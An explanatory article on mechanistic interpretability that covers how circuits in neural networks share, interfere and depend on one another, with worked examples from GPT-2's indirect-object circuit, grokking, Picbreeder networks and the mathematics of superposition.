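# Why interacting circuits make neural networks hard to understand and edit

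## What are circuits in a neural network, and how can they interact?

A circuit is a subset of a trained neural network's components and connections that together carry out a particular job, such as detecting a curve in a picture or choosing the name that should end a sentence. Circuits became a main object of study around 2020 for researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to reconstruct how networks arrive at their outputs. A network contains many circuits that share components, interfere with one another and rely on one another, so a researcher can rarely study or change one alone.

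These circuits form during training rather than by an engineer's design. Quanta Magazine's *Why Language Models Are So Hard To Understand* describes how developers start with random numbers and have the model predict the next word of a text, trillions of times over. After each attempt, a separate algorithm adjusts the numbers to make the right word slightly more likely. Developers can read every number in the finished model, of which there may be billions or even trillions, but they can't tell from the numbers alone how the model works.

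### Neurons, layers and the residual stream

Most of those numbers are weights, and the simplest component they belong to is the neuron, one hidden unit of the network. A neuron multiplies each of its inputs *x* by a weight *w*, adds up the products together with a constant *b*, and passes the sum through a nonlinear function *f*:

activation = *f*(*w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*x*ₙ + *b*)

In many networks, *f* returns the sum if it is positive and zero otherwise. Neurons are arranged in layers, and in the simplest designs each layer's activations are the inputs to the next. Weights stay fixed after training, but activations are computed anew for each input. Overwriting an activation therefore affects only a single run, whereas overwriting a weight changes the model itself.

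Current language models are transformers, which have more kinds of parts. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. That vector is the starting value of what Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call the residual stream. The stream is a running vector, one for each token position, that every later component reads from and adds to. Each transformer layer adds to the stream twice, first through a set of attention heads and then through an MLP block, which is a layer of neurons of the kind just described. The heads turn the stream *x* into *x* plus the sum of their outputs, and the MLP block adds its own output to that. After the last layer, a final step converts the stream into a score for every token in the vocabulary. These scores, called logits, determine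 the model's probabilities for the next token.

An MLP block works on one position at a time. Only attention heads copy information between positions, always from earlier text to later text. To choose where to copy from, a head computes a "query" at the current position and a "key" at each earlier one, then gives the most weight to, or "attends to," the positions whose keys best match the query. A separate set of parameters determines what it copies from them.

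The residual stream is a crowded channel that does no computing of its own. Elhage and colleagues note that a single MLP block typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions. Halfway through a fifty-layer model, the neurons that have already written to the stream therefore outnumber its dimensions by a hundred to one, and about as many in later layers have yet to read from it. A single head writes to only a small part of the stream, often 64 or 128 dimensions, so two heads can easily avoid overlapping, but there are too many components for all of them to do so.

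### Features and circuits

The current use of the word "circuit" goes back to *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020), an essay by OpenAI researchers who had spent thousands of hours examining the neurons of InceptionV1, an image classifier. They made three claims, which they called speculative. The first was that the basic units of a network are features, properties of the input that the network represents as directions in a layer's activation space. A direction is a weighted combination of neurons or, in the simplest case, a single neuron. The second was that weights connect features into circuits, which people can study and understand. The third was that similar features and circuits form in different networks, though they acknowledged that they had only anecdotal evidence for this.

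Olah and colleagues' best-supported example is a family of neurons that detect curved lines, each responding to one orientation. They tested these neurons with artificial images and rotated photographs, and also worked out the mechanism from the weights. Each curve detector gets its input mainly from simpler curve detectors in the previous layer. The weights from detectors with a similar orientation are positive and arranged along the shape of the curve, while the weights from those with the opposite orientation are negative. Setting the weights by hand in this pattern produced neurons that behaved much like the originals. A larger circuit detects dogs' heads. For three layers, it has separate pathways for left-facing and right-facing heads, which inhibit each other. The pathways then merge in neurons that respond to both.

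Work on language models has mostly used circuits made of coarser parts, namely whole attention heads and MLP blocks. The connections are routes through the residual stream that carry one component's output to another. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) define a circuit as a sparse set of components and connections that recovers a substantial fraction of the full model's performance on a task. They add that, under this definition, what counts as the circuit depends on how the researcher draws the graph, selects the connections and scores the result.

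### Ablation and activation patching

To find a circuit, a researcher has to learn which components a behaviour depends on, usually by altering part of the model's computation and seeing what changes. In *PatchLens*, Lincroft, Chan and colleagues (2026) present a browser tool they built to teach these experiments to non-experts. Their example uses a language model that continues "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris" and "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome".

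Ablation is the blunter method. The researcher runs the Colosseum sentence and notes the logit of "Rome", then runs it again with one component switched off, for example by setting the output of one MLP block to zero. If the logit falls, the answer depended on that block, but it is hard to know what the block contributed. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) point out in *How to use and interpret activation patching* that the model's activations also carry the information that the sentence is in English and that it states a location, and an ablation may remove any of this. Zero is also an arbitrary value, and later components may need the block's usual output to work properly. Many researchers therefore set the output to its average over many inputs, which removes only what varies between them.

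Activation patching replaces the activation with its value from another input:

1. Run the Eiffel Tower sentence and save the activations.
2. Run the Colosseum sentence and note the logits of "Rome" and "Paris".
3. Run the Colosseum sentence again. At one chosen component and position, overwrite the activation with the saved one, and let the network compute everything after that point as usual.
4. Compare the logits with those from step 2, then repeat with the next component.

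When Lincroft and colleagues copied the state at the word "Tower" in layer 20 into the other sentence at the same layer, the prediction changed from "Rome" to "Paris", so that state carried the landmark's identity. A component that encodes only that some place name should come next has nearly the same activation in both runs, so patching it does not change the prediction. The method detects only what differs between the two sentences, so its results depend heavily on which pair is chosen.

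The direction of copying also matters. Suppose the researcher is studying the answer "Rome". If pasting an activation from the Colosseum run into the Eiffel Tower run produces "Rome", that activation is sufficient to restore the behaviour. If pasting an activation from the Eiffel Tower run into the Colosseum run removes "Rome", the activation it replaced was necessary. An activation can pass one test and fail the other. Heimersheim and Nanda describe a component C that needs both A and B, so restoring A alone does not restore the behaviour, but disrupting A alone destroys it. If C needs only one of the two, restoring either is enough and disrupting either has no effect, so a researcher who only disrupts components one at a time will wrongly conclude that A and B are both irrelevant.

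### A worked example: indirect object identification

The standard teaching example of a circuit in a language model comes from *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022), which studied how GPT-2 small identifies the indirect object of a sentence. OpenAI released the model in 2019, with twelve layers of twelve attention heads each. It was small even by 2022 standards, but researchers still return to the circuit. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) used the same task because the right answer is a single token, the sentences vary in controlled ways, and there is existing literature on the circuit to compare with.

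The task is to continue a sentence like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with the indirect object, "Mary". A simple way to find the answer is to list the names so far, remove any that occurs twice, and output the one that remains. Wang and colleagues measured success by the logit of the right name minus the logit of the wrong one. Over 100,000 sentences, the difference averaged 3.56, which corresponds to odds of about 35 to 1, and the model ranked the right name higher 99.3 per cent of the time.

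They worked backwards from the output. First they looked for heads that affect the logits directly, then for heads that affect those heads, and so on. For this they developed path patching, a form of activation patching that changes what one component passes to another along a chosen route and leaves the other routes alone. The replacement activations came from sentences with three unrelated names, where no name repeats and no answer is right. They arrived at 26 heads in seven classes (layers count from 0):

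| Class of head | Number | Layers | Token at which they act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duplicate token | 3 | 0 and 3 | second "John" |
| Previous token | 2 | 2 and 4 | "went" |
| Induction | 4 | 5 and 6 | second "John" |
| S-inhibition | 4 | 7 and 8 | final "to" |
| Name mover | 3 | 9 and 10 | final "to" |
| Negative name mover | 2 | 10 and 11 | final "to" |
| Backup name mover | 8 | 9 to 11 | final "to" |

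Information reaches the output in stages. At the second "John", duplicate token heads attend back to the first "John" and write into the residual stream that this name has occurred before, and where. A longer route provides the same information. Previous token heads copy information about the first "John" onto the next word, "went", and induction heads at the second "John" use that information to find "went". S-inhibition heads (the S stands for subject) then carry the result to the end of the sentence, where they change the queries of the name mover heads so that these attend less to "John". The name movers copy whatever name they attend to, which is now mostly "Mary".

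The S-inhibition heads pass on two pieces of information, the repeated name and its position. Wang and colleagues separated their effects by patching in activations from sentences where one or both were wrong. If *p* is 1 for a correct position signal and −1 for an inverted one, and *n* is 1 for the correct name, 0 for a random one and −1 for the wrong one, the logit difference is roughly 2.31*p* + 0.99*n*. Position therefore has more than twice the effect of the name. When both were inverted, the measured difference fell from 3.55 to −3.16, so the model's output favored "John" almost as strongly as it had favored "Mary".

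Two classes of head fit this explanation less well. The negative name movers make the right answer less likely, which Wang and colleagues guess might reduce the model's loss when it is wrong. The backup name movers contribute little until someone ablates the regular name movers.

Wang and colleagues tested this account by ablating every head outside the circuit, and the remaining 26 kept 87 per cent of the logit difference. If the model relies on detecting the repeated name, repeating the other name as well should cause errors, and it did. After a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" was inserted, the model ranked "John" above "Mary" 23 per cent of the time, up from 0.7 per cent. An extra mention of "John" instead caused no such increase.

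But the model also uses components outside the circuit. A targeted search found sets of heads whose removal made the circuit's logit difference and the full model's differ by up to 3.09, almost as much as the whole effect. The circuit's 26 heads also leave out the MLP blocks, and ablating all the MLP blocks after the first layer made the model prefer the wrong name. Later work has questioned whether there is a single circuit to find. Makou and colleagues point to findings that circuits traced sentence by sentence fall into several families, and that the published circuit can fail on ordinary inputs.

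### Sharing, interference and dependence

Nearly every difficulty in taking networks apart comes down to one of three relations between circuits.

Circuits can share components. For example, the induction heads are better known for continuing repeated sequences, so that after "A B … A" they make "B" more likely. Two of the four do this when GPT-2 small processes a sequence of random tokens that appears twice. In the name task, the same heads indicate where the first "John" appeared, so ablating them to study repetition also impairs the model's choice of names.

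Circuits may also interfere with each other through shared neurons or directions. InceptionV1 has a neuron that responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars, so a photograph of a car also sends a signal through the connections used to detect cats. Neither circuit benefits from the other's activity, whereas both circuits in the previous example need the induction heads' output. Olah and colleagues point out that if a neuron with five meanings connects to another with five meanings, the weight between them represents 25 connections that nobody can consider separately. They traced such neurons to superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has dimensions.

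Finally, one circuit may depend on another's output or compensate for its loss. A previous token head and an induction head form a small circuit whose result the S-inhibition heads use. If that result changes, the S-inhibition heads suppress the wrong name, even though they have not been altered themselves. Compensation is harder to see because it hides the damage. When Wang and colleagues ablated all three name movers, the logit difference fell by only 5 per cent because the backups took over.

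A single ablation often cannot distinguish these cases. If ablating a component harms two behaviours, their circuits may share that component, or one circuit may feed the other. If it harms nothing, the component may be irrelevant or may have a substitute. Path patching can resolve some of this ambiguity by showing whether an effect travels directly or through another component, but only for the routes and sentences that researchers test.

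Software engineers have faced the same problem, and their standard answer is the modular program. In *On the Criteria To Be Used in Decomposing Systems into Modules*, Parnas (1972) listed three expected benefits: separate groups can build the modules with little communication, a programmer can change one module drastically without changing the others, and a reader can study the system one module at a time. He also quoted a textbook's claim that engineers can test each module independently and trace an error to the module that contains it.

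Parnas showed that dividing a program into pieces does not by itself secure any of this. He divided a small indexing program in two ways. In the first, each processing step was a module, and every module worked directly on the stored lines of text, so changing how the program stored them meant changing every module. In the second, one module handled storage and hid the details from the others, so the same change affected only that module. He observed that the two versions could still be identical once assembled into running code. The boundaries between modules exist in the version that people read and edit. A trained network has no such version, so its developers have only the running code and must find any modules in it themselves.

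## Why does training make circuits share parts?

Ordinary training has no step that keeps circuits separate. A programmer who follows Parnas decides where one module ends and the next begins before writing either. Gradient descent, the standard training method, only adjusts weights to reduce the loss, which measures how wrong the network's outputs are on average. A network with badly tangled circuits can have the same loss as one whose circuits are separate.

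### One weight, two tasks

Each training step starts by computing the gradient, which gives the slope of the loss for every weight, or how fast the loss would rise if that weight increased. The algorithm then moves each weight a small distance downhill. Because the loss is an average over examples, the slope is too. If a fraction *p* of the examples belong to task A and the rest to task B, a weight *w* that both tasks use changes by

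Δ*w* = −*η* × [*p* × (slope of A's loss) + (1 − *p*) × (slope of B's loss)]

where *η* is a small positive number that sets the size of the step.

Suppose tasks A and B share a weight *w*. A's loss is (*w* − 3)², B's is (*w* − 1)², and nine in ten training examples belong to A. Training settles at *w* = 2.8, where the gradients from A's and B's examples cancel. A's loss is then only 0.04, while B's is 3.24. Training can reduce B's loss further only by changing other weights.

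If B has two weights of its own, *g* and *v*, its output can be *gw* + *v*. The right answer for B is still 1, and *w* must still be 3 for A. Both losses are now zero whenever *v* = 1 − 3*g*, which has infinitely many solutions. With *g* = 0 and *v* = 1, B doesn't use *w*. With *g* = 1 and *v* = −2, B uses A's weight and subtracts 2. The loss is the same for both, so training stops at whichever solution it reaches. The two networks give the same outputs until somebody changes *w* from 3 to 4 to alter A. B's output then stays at 1 in the first network but rises to 2 in the second. B is independent of A only in the solution with *g* = 0.

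A language model's training loss is summed over every kind of text in the training data, and it contains no information about which circuit a weight belongs to. Developers can add a term that rewards keeping circuits separate, but the usual loss for predicting the next token has no such term.

### Reuse of existing parts

Some sharing arises because gradient descent can reuse parts the model already has, not just because of where training happened to stop. If a model already has attention heads that copy a word from earlier in the text, then for a new task that involves copying, gradient descent only has to add a signal that directs those heads, rather than build a second set.

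In *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*, Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023) found this kind of reuse in GPT-2 medium, a larger version of the model in which Wang and colleagues traced the indirect-object circuit. They first located the same circuit in the larger model, then used path patching on a seemingly unrelated task called Colored Objects. In this task, the text lists, say, a blue pencil, a black necklace and a yellow lighter, and the model has to give the colour of the pencil.

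GPT-2 medium handles the two tasks in much the same way. Largely the same duplicate token and induction heads detect the second "John" and the second "pencil", and largely the same mover heads produce the answer. The main difference is that inhibition heads direct the movers in the name task, while in the colour task "content gatherer" heads pass the movers information about which object the question refers to. When Merullo and colleagues stopped these heads from attending to the question, accuracy fell to 35 per cent, roughly what guessing among three colours would give.

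They took the most important 2 per cent of heads for each task. The two circuits contained 32 different heads in total, and 25 of these (78 per cent) belonged to both. The figure depends on that cut-off, and they acknowledge that they have no exact way to measure overlap. Some pairs of circuits overlap far less. They point out that the circuit GPT-2 small uses to judge whether one number is greater than another shares essentially no heads with its name circuit.

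Merullo and colleagues then used the overlap to repair the model. GPT-2 medium always named one of the three listed colours but picked the right one only 49.6 per cent of the time. The inhibition heads were also active on this task, but they spread their attention over all the colours, so they did not help the mover heads select the right one. The researchers forced three inhibition heads and one negative mover head to attend equally to the two wrong colours. Accuracy rose to 93.7 per cent, with no new mistakes. Adjusting only the inhibition heads raised it to 81.5 per cent.

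The researchers supplied the information about which colours were wrong, so the higher accuracy does not show that GPT-2 medium could have solved the task unaided. Better evidence comes from the downstream mover heads, which the researchers had not altered but which attended less to the wrong colours, as expected from the name circuit. The connection between inhibition heads and mover heads therefore works on colours as well as names, even though the model fails to use it properly for colours.

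Researchers can't tell from a finished model whether its heads acquired a second function because that was easier than forming new heads, but studies of models during training offer some support for this explanation. *A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models* (Kendiukhov, 2025) describes an analysis of 34 transformers in which previous token heads formed first, and induction heads then formed in later layers, using the earlier heads' output. The review also reports that models fit new facts into their circuits more efficiently when the facts relate to something they have already learned.

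### Old solutions beside new ones

A network may also keep a circuit it no longer needs. The best-known cases come from small networks trained on modular arithmetic, in which numbers wrap around like the hours on a clock, so 9 + 5 = 2 modulo 12. A network can solve a set of these problems by memorising the answers or by learning a general method, and it may do one and then the other.

*Are UFOs Real?* (Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues, 2026) shows a typical run in which a two-layer transformer learned division modulo 97. In fewer than 1,000 steps, it got at least 99 per cent of its training problems right, but for tens of thousands of steps after that it solved almost none of the problems it had not seen. It reached 99 per cent on those only after about 79,000 steps. Researchers call this delayed generalisation "grokking". The regular patterns behind the general method were faintly visible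 in the neurons and attention weights much earlier, even though the change looks sudden on a graph of accuracy. Sheppard and colleagues note that Nanda and colleagues saw the same gradual growth in 2023, in a small transformer that learned modular addition.

For much of training, one set of weights holds both a memorising circuit and a partly built general one. The two agree on the training problems, so minimising the loss alone does little to remove either. Nanda and colleagues raised the possibility of a "cleanup" period in which the obsolete memorised circuits disappear (cited in Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025, *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*). Weight decay, a common addition to training that shrinks every weight slightly at each step, may be part of the explanation. With weight decay, a circuit lasts only if the gradient keeps restoring its weights, and the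 gradient restores a memorising circuit less strongly once the general one gives the same answers.

Weight decay can't fully explain grokking, since Sheppard and colleagues cite cases of grokking without it. Cleanup is also far from guaranteed. Kumar and colleagues note that grokking depends on the exact amount of weight decay and the size of the dataset, and they expect more complications when one model is learning many abilities at once. They list several larger systems that seem to have kept a collection of partial methods. Anthropic's Claude, for example, added 36 and 59 partly by combining rough estimates of the two numbers. A transformer trained on moves from the board game Othello kept track of the board with many narrow rules, some of which applied only to particular squares. Changing one of these methods leaves the others in place, so they make a model hard to edit in a similar way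 to leftover memorised answers, although they aren't memorised answers themselves.

### Competition for room

Circuits also share parts because a network has too few parts to give each circuit its own. *Toy Models of Superposition*, a 2022 study of very small networks, found that a network can lower its loss by representing more features, but that the features interfere with each other once there are more than it can place at right angles.

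Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Why Larger Models Learn More*, worked out which tasks lose when room runs short. The team, which included researchers from Goodfire, an interpretability company, trained networks on 32 simple prediction tasks that all had to pass through one shared layer. The tasks differed in how often they appeared, and each depended on features of its own, some more important than others. If a task has frequency *π* and one of its features has importance *λ*, then that feature's utility is

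*u* = *π* × *λ*

Huang and colleagues proved that a layer with room for *N* features minimises the loss by keeping the *N* with the highest utility, whichever tasks they serve. For example, suppose a common task supplies 95 per cent of the examples and a rare one supplies 5 per cent, and the features of each have importance 1, 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on. The common task's first four features have utilities of about 0.95, 0.24, 0.11 and 0.06. The rare task's best feature has a utility of 0.05, so the layer needs room for five features before it keeps any from the rare task.

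A narrow network responds to rare examples, but the change doesn't last. In one experiment, Huang and colleagues withheld the rare task for 1,280 steps at a time and then supplied the missing examples in a single batch. Narrow networks briefly encoded the task after each batch, then lost it as training on the common tasks resumed. Wider networks kept some of what they had learned and built on it when the next batch of rare examples came. This happens because a task's updates to the weights shrink as the network's error on that task falls. In a wide network, the common tasks soon have little error left, so their updates become too weak to overwrite the rare one.

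They found a similar pattern in language models with 4 million to 4 billion parameters. They mixed two invented tasks into ordinary training text, using random tokens so that the tasks were unlikely to appear elsewhere. Only the larger models learned the rarer versions. They also measured whether updates from ordinary text pointed in the direction that one of the tasks required, looking at the neurons most involved in that task. Their measure was cosine similarity, which is zero when two directions are at right angles. It averaged 0.10 and varied widely from batch to batch in a model with 20 million parameters, but was close to zero in one with a billion.

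We can't conclude from Huang and colleagues' experiments that large models have separate circuits. Sharing could not have helped the networks in the first experiments, because each task had its own features. Huang and colleagues measured whether a model learns and retains a rare task, and a model can do both while its circuits share most of their parts. They did not test models above 4 billion parameters.

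*Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) argues that the number of features a model has to encode grows with its capacity, because internet text contains a long tail of useful concepts. One piece of evidence is that sparse autoencoders, which split activations into separate features, need longer lists of features for larger models. If this is right, making a model larger shifts the competition for capacity to rarer features but doesn't end it.

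### The fractured entangled representation hypothesis

Kumar and colleagues suspect that networks could perform well without much of this tangle. Under their "fractured entangled representation" hypothesis, a network trained in the usual way towards a fixed objective tends to fracture concepts, using several disconnected mechanisms where one would do. It also tends to entangle them, so that behaviours that should be independent affect one another. The ideal is instead a "unified factored representation", which encodes each regularity once and keeps independent properties apart. By that standard, it is a good sign that GPT-2 medium uses the same mover heads for names and colours, because both tasks need copying.

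Their main evidence comes from Picbreeder, a website where people bred pictures. A user saw 15 images, chose one or more as parents, and got a new generation of variants. A small neural network produced each image by taking the coordinates of each pixel and returning its colour. Over the generations, an evolutionary algorithm changed the network's weights and added neurons and connections. Users didn't have to aim for a particular picture and often followed whatever looked interesting.

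Kumar and colleagues took a network that had evolved to draw a skull and rearranged it into regular layers without changing what it computed. They then trained a second network with the same layered design, starting from random weights, to reproduce the skull by gradient descent. The two networks' pictures look identical. Each network's only input is a position in the image, so the researchers could draw every neuron's activation as a picture and compare the networks' internals completely, which nobody can do for a language model.

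In the evolved network, left-right symmetry appears in the early layers and persists, and different neurons correspond to the outline, the eyes, the nose and the mouth. The trained network shows a patchwork of irregular patterns, with no symmetry until the output layer. Changing a single weight in the evolved network could open the skull's mouth or make it wink, while such changes in the trained network distorted the whole picture. The results were similar for images of a butterfly and an apple. The trained network still looked disordered when the researchers examined combinations of neurons and moved the weights in random directions, which they did in case its features were spread over many neurons.

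Their explanation is the order of learning. Among the skull's ancestors, symmetry appeared first, then something like a face, and only later a skull, so each new detail built on structure that was already there. Gradient descent fitted both halves of the skull at once, and nothing in that process favored connecting them. They suspect that a similar problem arises in language models when arithmetic and calculus appear in the same training data. Calculus requires arithmetic before the model has learned a reliable general method for it, so the model may develop separate arithmetic shortcuts for use in calculus. The evolutionary algorithm itself does not seem to be decisive, because in a 2011 experiment the same kind of algorithm, given a Picbreeder image as its explicit target, produced networks with many more neurons and connections than the originals.

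An obvious objection is that these networks are tiny and each draws one picture, and Kumar and colleagues themselves call the setting a toy domain. Training on a single skull also puts very little pressure on a network to learn that skulls are symmetric, whereas a language model's training data contains countless examples of the same regularity. Kumar and colleagues concede that training on many skulls might produce a unified representation, but they don't test this. Picbreeder's users could also keep breeding the networks whose offspring looked coherent, so it is not very surprising that small changes to the surviving networks gave coherent pictures. The skull example shows that an orderly network can exist where gradient descent found a disorderly one, but it can't be used to estimate how disorderly large models are.

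For language models, the evidence is mostly behavioural. GPT-3 could add up pencils, pens and erasers but failed on the same sum with chickens, ducks and geese, which suggests that it used different methods for the two. GPT-4 gets both right. The methods may have merged, or GPT-4 may have enough separate methods to cover both cases, and its answers alone don't show which.

If training a network on one thing damages another because the two are entangled, better-organised networks should forget less. Two of the hypothesis's original proponents have since tested this prediction in *Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting* (Lehman and Stanley, 2026). They repeatedly trained evolved and conventional picture networks on one region of an image, for instance to open and close the skull's mouth, and measured the damage elsewhere. After 30 rounds, the evolved networks had kept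 the rest of the picture largely intact, while the conventional ones had visibly degraded. But both kinds forgot a great deal when trained to paint an arbitrary X on one side of the skull. Good organisation therefore protects a network when the change fits that organisation, but offers little protection otherwise.

The test may have favoured the evolved networks, because the first targets came from altering single weights in them. Lehman and Stanley tried to rule this out by using an image-editing model to make new versions of the skull, with a smaller nose or a differently opened mouth. The evolved network still forgot less, although some edited targets worked better than others.

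They also added spare neurons to the evolved networks, connected so weakly at first that the pictures did not change. The more neurons they added, the more the networks forgot. Huang and colleagues found that wider networks retain rare tasks better, which seems to contradict this result. But their networks kept training on the common tasks and, at intervals, the rare one, so the loss penalised damage to either. Lehman and Stanley trained on only part of the picture, so gradient descent could use the new neurons to fit that part, and no example from the rest corrected the side effects.

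Other work from 2026 suggests that gradient descent does not always produce such disorder. *Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime* (2026) used the Picbreeder networks as a reference and reports that orderly, reusable circuits emerge, but only within a narrow range of depth and connectivity. Sheppard and colleagues, two of whom also wrote the 2025 paper, trained more regular butterfly networks with gradient descent by adding a loss term that rewards regularity. Both results fit the two-task example, in which the ordinary loss was the same for a separate solution and a tangled one. But the picture networks in all these tests are very small, so the objection about scale still applies.

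## How can circuits share neurons and still work?

Circuits can share neurons because only a few circuits are active at a time. Text about medieval castles rarely involves car engines, so a language model can use the same neurons for both subjects. When two circuits that share neurons are active together, they interfere with each other. The theory of superposition describes when the extra room gained by sharing neurons outweighs this interference, first for features that a network only stores and then for circuits that compute with them.

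### Storing more features than dimensions

Most of the theory starts from the model in *Toy Models of Superposition*. A very small network receives a list *x* of *n* feature values, compresses it into *m* numbers, with *m* smaller than *n*, and then has to reproduce the original list:

*h* = *Wx*

*x′* = ReLU(*W*ᵀ*h* + *b*) = ReLU(*W*ᵀ*Wx* + *b*)

The matrix *W* gives each feature a direction in a space of *m* dimensions. The compressed vector *h* is the sum of the active features' directions, each multiplied by the feature's value. To read a feature back, the network multiplies *h* by *W*ᵀ, which measures how far *h* points along that feature's direction. It then adds a constant *b* and applies ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero. Training minimises the squared difference between *x* and *x′*, with more weight on the more important features.

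The smallest interesting case has three features in two dimensions. Let *b* = 0, and let the three directions have length 1 and point 120 degrees apart, like the spokes of a three-spoked wheel. Each feature then adds its full value to its own reading and −0.5 times its value to each of the other two. If every active feature has the value 1, the results are:

| Active features | Readings before ReLU | Readings after ReLU | Total squared error |
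|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 0 |
| First | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 | 0 |
| First and second | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 | 0.5 |
| All three | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 3 |

A single active feature is recovered exactly, because ReLU sets the false readings of −0.5 for the other two to zero. When two features are active, each is read as half its true value. When all three are active, they cancel out completely. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey of the theory, that no other way of reading *h* could recover the three features, since *h* is the same as when nothing is active.

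Whether this arrangement is worthwhile depends on how often features occur together. If each feature is active with probability *p*, independently of the others, the average squared error is 1.5*p*² + 1.5*p*³. The alternative is to give two features a dimension each and drop the third, which gives an error of *p*. When each feature is active on one input in a hundred, the error is about 0.00015 with sharing and 0.01 with dropping, about 66 times as large. Sharing gives the larger error only when *p* is above about 0.46.

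The benefit depends on ReLU. Without it, the readings of −0.5 would count as errors every time a single feature was active. For rare features, the error would be about 1.5*p*, more than the error from dropping one feature. *Toy Models of Superposition* shows that a purely linear model never gains from representing more features than it has dimensions. Trained networks with ReLU often learn a slightly negative *b* as well, which also removes small positive false readings. This weakens the true readings a little, but larger weights offset the effect.

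In one of the paper's experiments, networks with five dimensions had to store 20 features of decreasing importance. When every feature was active on every input, the networks kept the five most important and ignored the rest. As the features became sparser, the networks represented more of them by letting their directions overlap, and the less important features overlapped first. Features often settled into regular shapes, such as opposite pairs, triangles and pentagons, though the paper warns that these shapes may be partly peculiar to the toy model. Networks also reduced clashes by placing features that often occur together at right angles where possible, and by placing features that rarely occur together in opposite directions.

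Much larger spaces have room for far more features, since the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. But some overlap is unavoidable. According to Shi and colleagues, if *n* features are directions of length 1 in *m* dimensions, the squared overlaps between each feature and every other add up to at least *n*(*n* − *m*)/*m*. For the three spokes, this minimum is 1.5, which is exactly the total their six overlaps of −0.5 produce when squared.

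The overlaps do little harm on ordinary inputs, but an attacker can exploit them by making many small changes to the input that all push the same reading in the same direction. In the toy models, vulnerability to such attacks more than tripled as superposition formed.

### Computing with shared neurons

Circuits compute with features as well as storing them, so *Toy Models of Superposition* also trained networks with 40 hidden neurons to output the absolute values of 100 features. The absolute value of *x* is ReLU(*x*) + ReLU(−*x*), so a dedicated circuit needs two neurons per feature, and 40 neurons could handle only 20 features this way. When the features were sparse enough, the networks shared neurons between features and approximated the absolute values of more features than they had neurons.

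Making the interference lopsided helped limit the damage. For example, a neuron might take in one feature with a weight of 2 and another with a weight of −½, and pass its activation on to their outputs with weights of ½ and 2. Each feature's own signal comes out at the right size, because 2 × ½ = 1. The second feature adds only ½ × ½ = ¼ to the first's output, but the first adds 2 × 2 = 4 to the second's. Another neuron then inhibits the second output so strongly that the total falls below zero, and the final ReLU sets it to zero.

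Hänni, Mendel and colleagues (2024), in *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition*, designed a layer that computes AND for every pair in a long list of true-or-false features. Each neuron receives a random selection of the features and adds a constant of −1 to their sum, so it stays at zero unless at least two of its inputs are true. To check whether features A and B are both true, one averages all the neurons that receive both. Suppose each neuron has a one-in-ten chance of receiving any given feature. If only A and B are true, the average is 1. If only A and C are true, about a tenth of those neurons also receive C and become active, so the average is about 0.1, an error small enough to ignore.

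Each answer is spread over many neurons, and each neuron contributes to many answers. The number of neurons the layer needs grows more slowly than the number of features, even though the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of features. However, these results are about very large networks. Shi and colleagues calculate that in one version, a single factor in the formula for the required width is about 25 billion for a million features.

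### Many circuits in one network

Real circuits usually run through several layers, so an error in one layer becomes part of the input to the next. To see how the errors add up, suppose a designer wants to fit *T* small circuits into one larger network without a residual stream. Each circuit has *d* neurons in every layer and the larger network has *D*, which is less than *Td*, so the circuits can't all have their own neurons. At most *z* circuits are active on any input. The neurons of an inactive circuit stay at zero even if their input contains a little noise.

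The designer copies each small neuron onto *S* neurons of the large network and reads its value as the average of the copies. Small neurons from the same circuit never share a neuron in the large network, because they are often active together. Two small neurons from different circuits may share at most one, so each can distort the other's reading by no more than 1/*S* of its own signal. The designer also reshuffles the allocation at each layer so that the same circuits don't keep overlapping.

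For example, suppose a network with 4,000 neurons per layer contains 2,000 circuits, each with four neurons per layer. The network has ten copies of each circuit neuron, and up to five circuits are active at once. The circuits have 8,000 neurons per layer in total, twice as many as the network. In each layer, each circuit uses 40 of the network's neurons, or 1 per cent, and each network neuron serves 20 circuits.

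Leakage starts when an active circuit turns on neurons that inactive circuits also use. An inactive circuit's readings should be zero, but they are now typically about √(*zd*/*D*) in size, or 7 per cent of a normal signal in this example. The inactive circuit's weights are still in the network, so in the next layer they multiply these false readings and pass them on.

Most of this noise reaches neurons that no active circuit is using. It is too weak to lift them above zero, so ReLU removes it. A neuron that an active circuit is using is already above zero, though, and adds whatever arrives to its activation. Each active circuit therefore picks up a little noise from many inactive ones. The noise in the inactive circuits doesn't accumulate, but in the active ones it does. Leaving out constant factors, the typical error in an active circuit from layer 2 onwards is

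error at layer *l* ≈ √((*l* − 1) × *zTd*²/*D*²)

In the example, this error is 10 per cent of a normal signal at layer 2, 20 per cent at layer 5 and 30 per cent at layer 10. The first layer does not have this kind of error because the designer can place the inputs exactly where each circuit needs them.

The errors stay this small only because each circuit uses a small fraction of the neurons. Any neuron that lets a signal through also lets noise through. When five circuits are active and each uses 1 per cent of the neurons, at least 95 per cent of the layer stays at zero and blocks the noise. If every circuit used the whole layer, nothing would block the noise, and the error would grow by a factor of about √(*Td*/*D*) at each layer. In the example that factor is 1.4, so an error of 7 per cent would exceed the signal after eight more layers.

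The number of circuits that fit follows from the same formula. If the designer also wants to guard against unlucky combinations of active circuits, the limit is roughly

*T* ≈ *D*²/(*z*²*d*²)

apart from logarithmic factors. A layer of the large network has *D*² weights, and the circuits together have *Td*² per layer, so the circuits can't have more weights in total than the network that contains them. Doubling the network's width makes room for about four times as many circuits. Storage is much cheaper, since the number of features that a layer can merely hold grows exponentially with its width.

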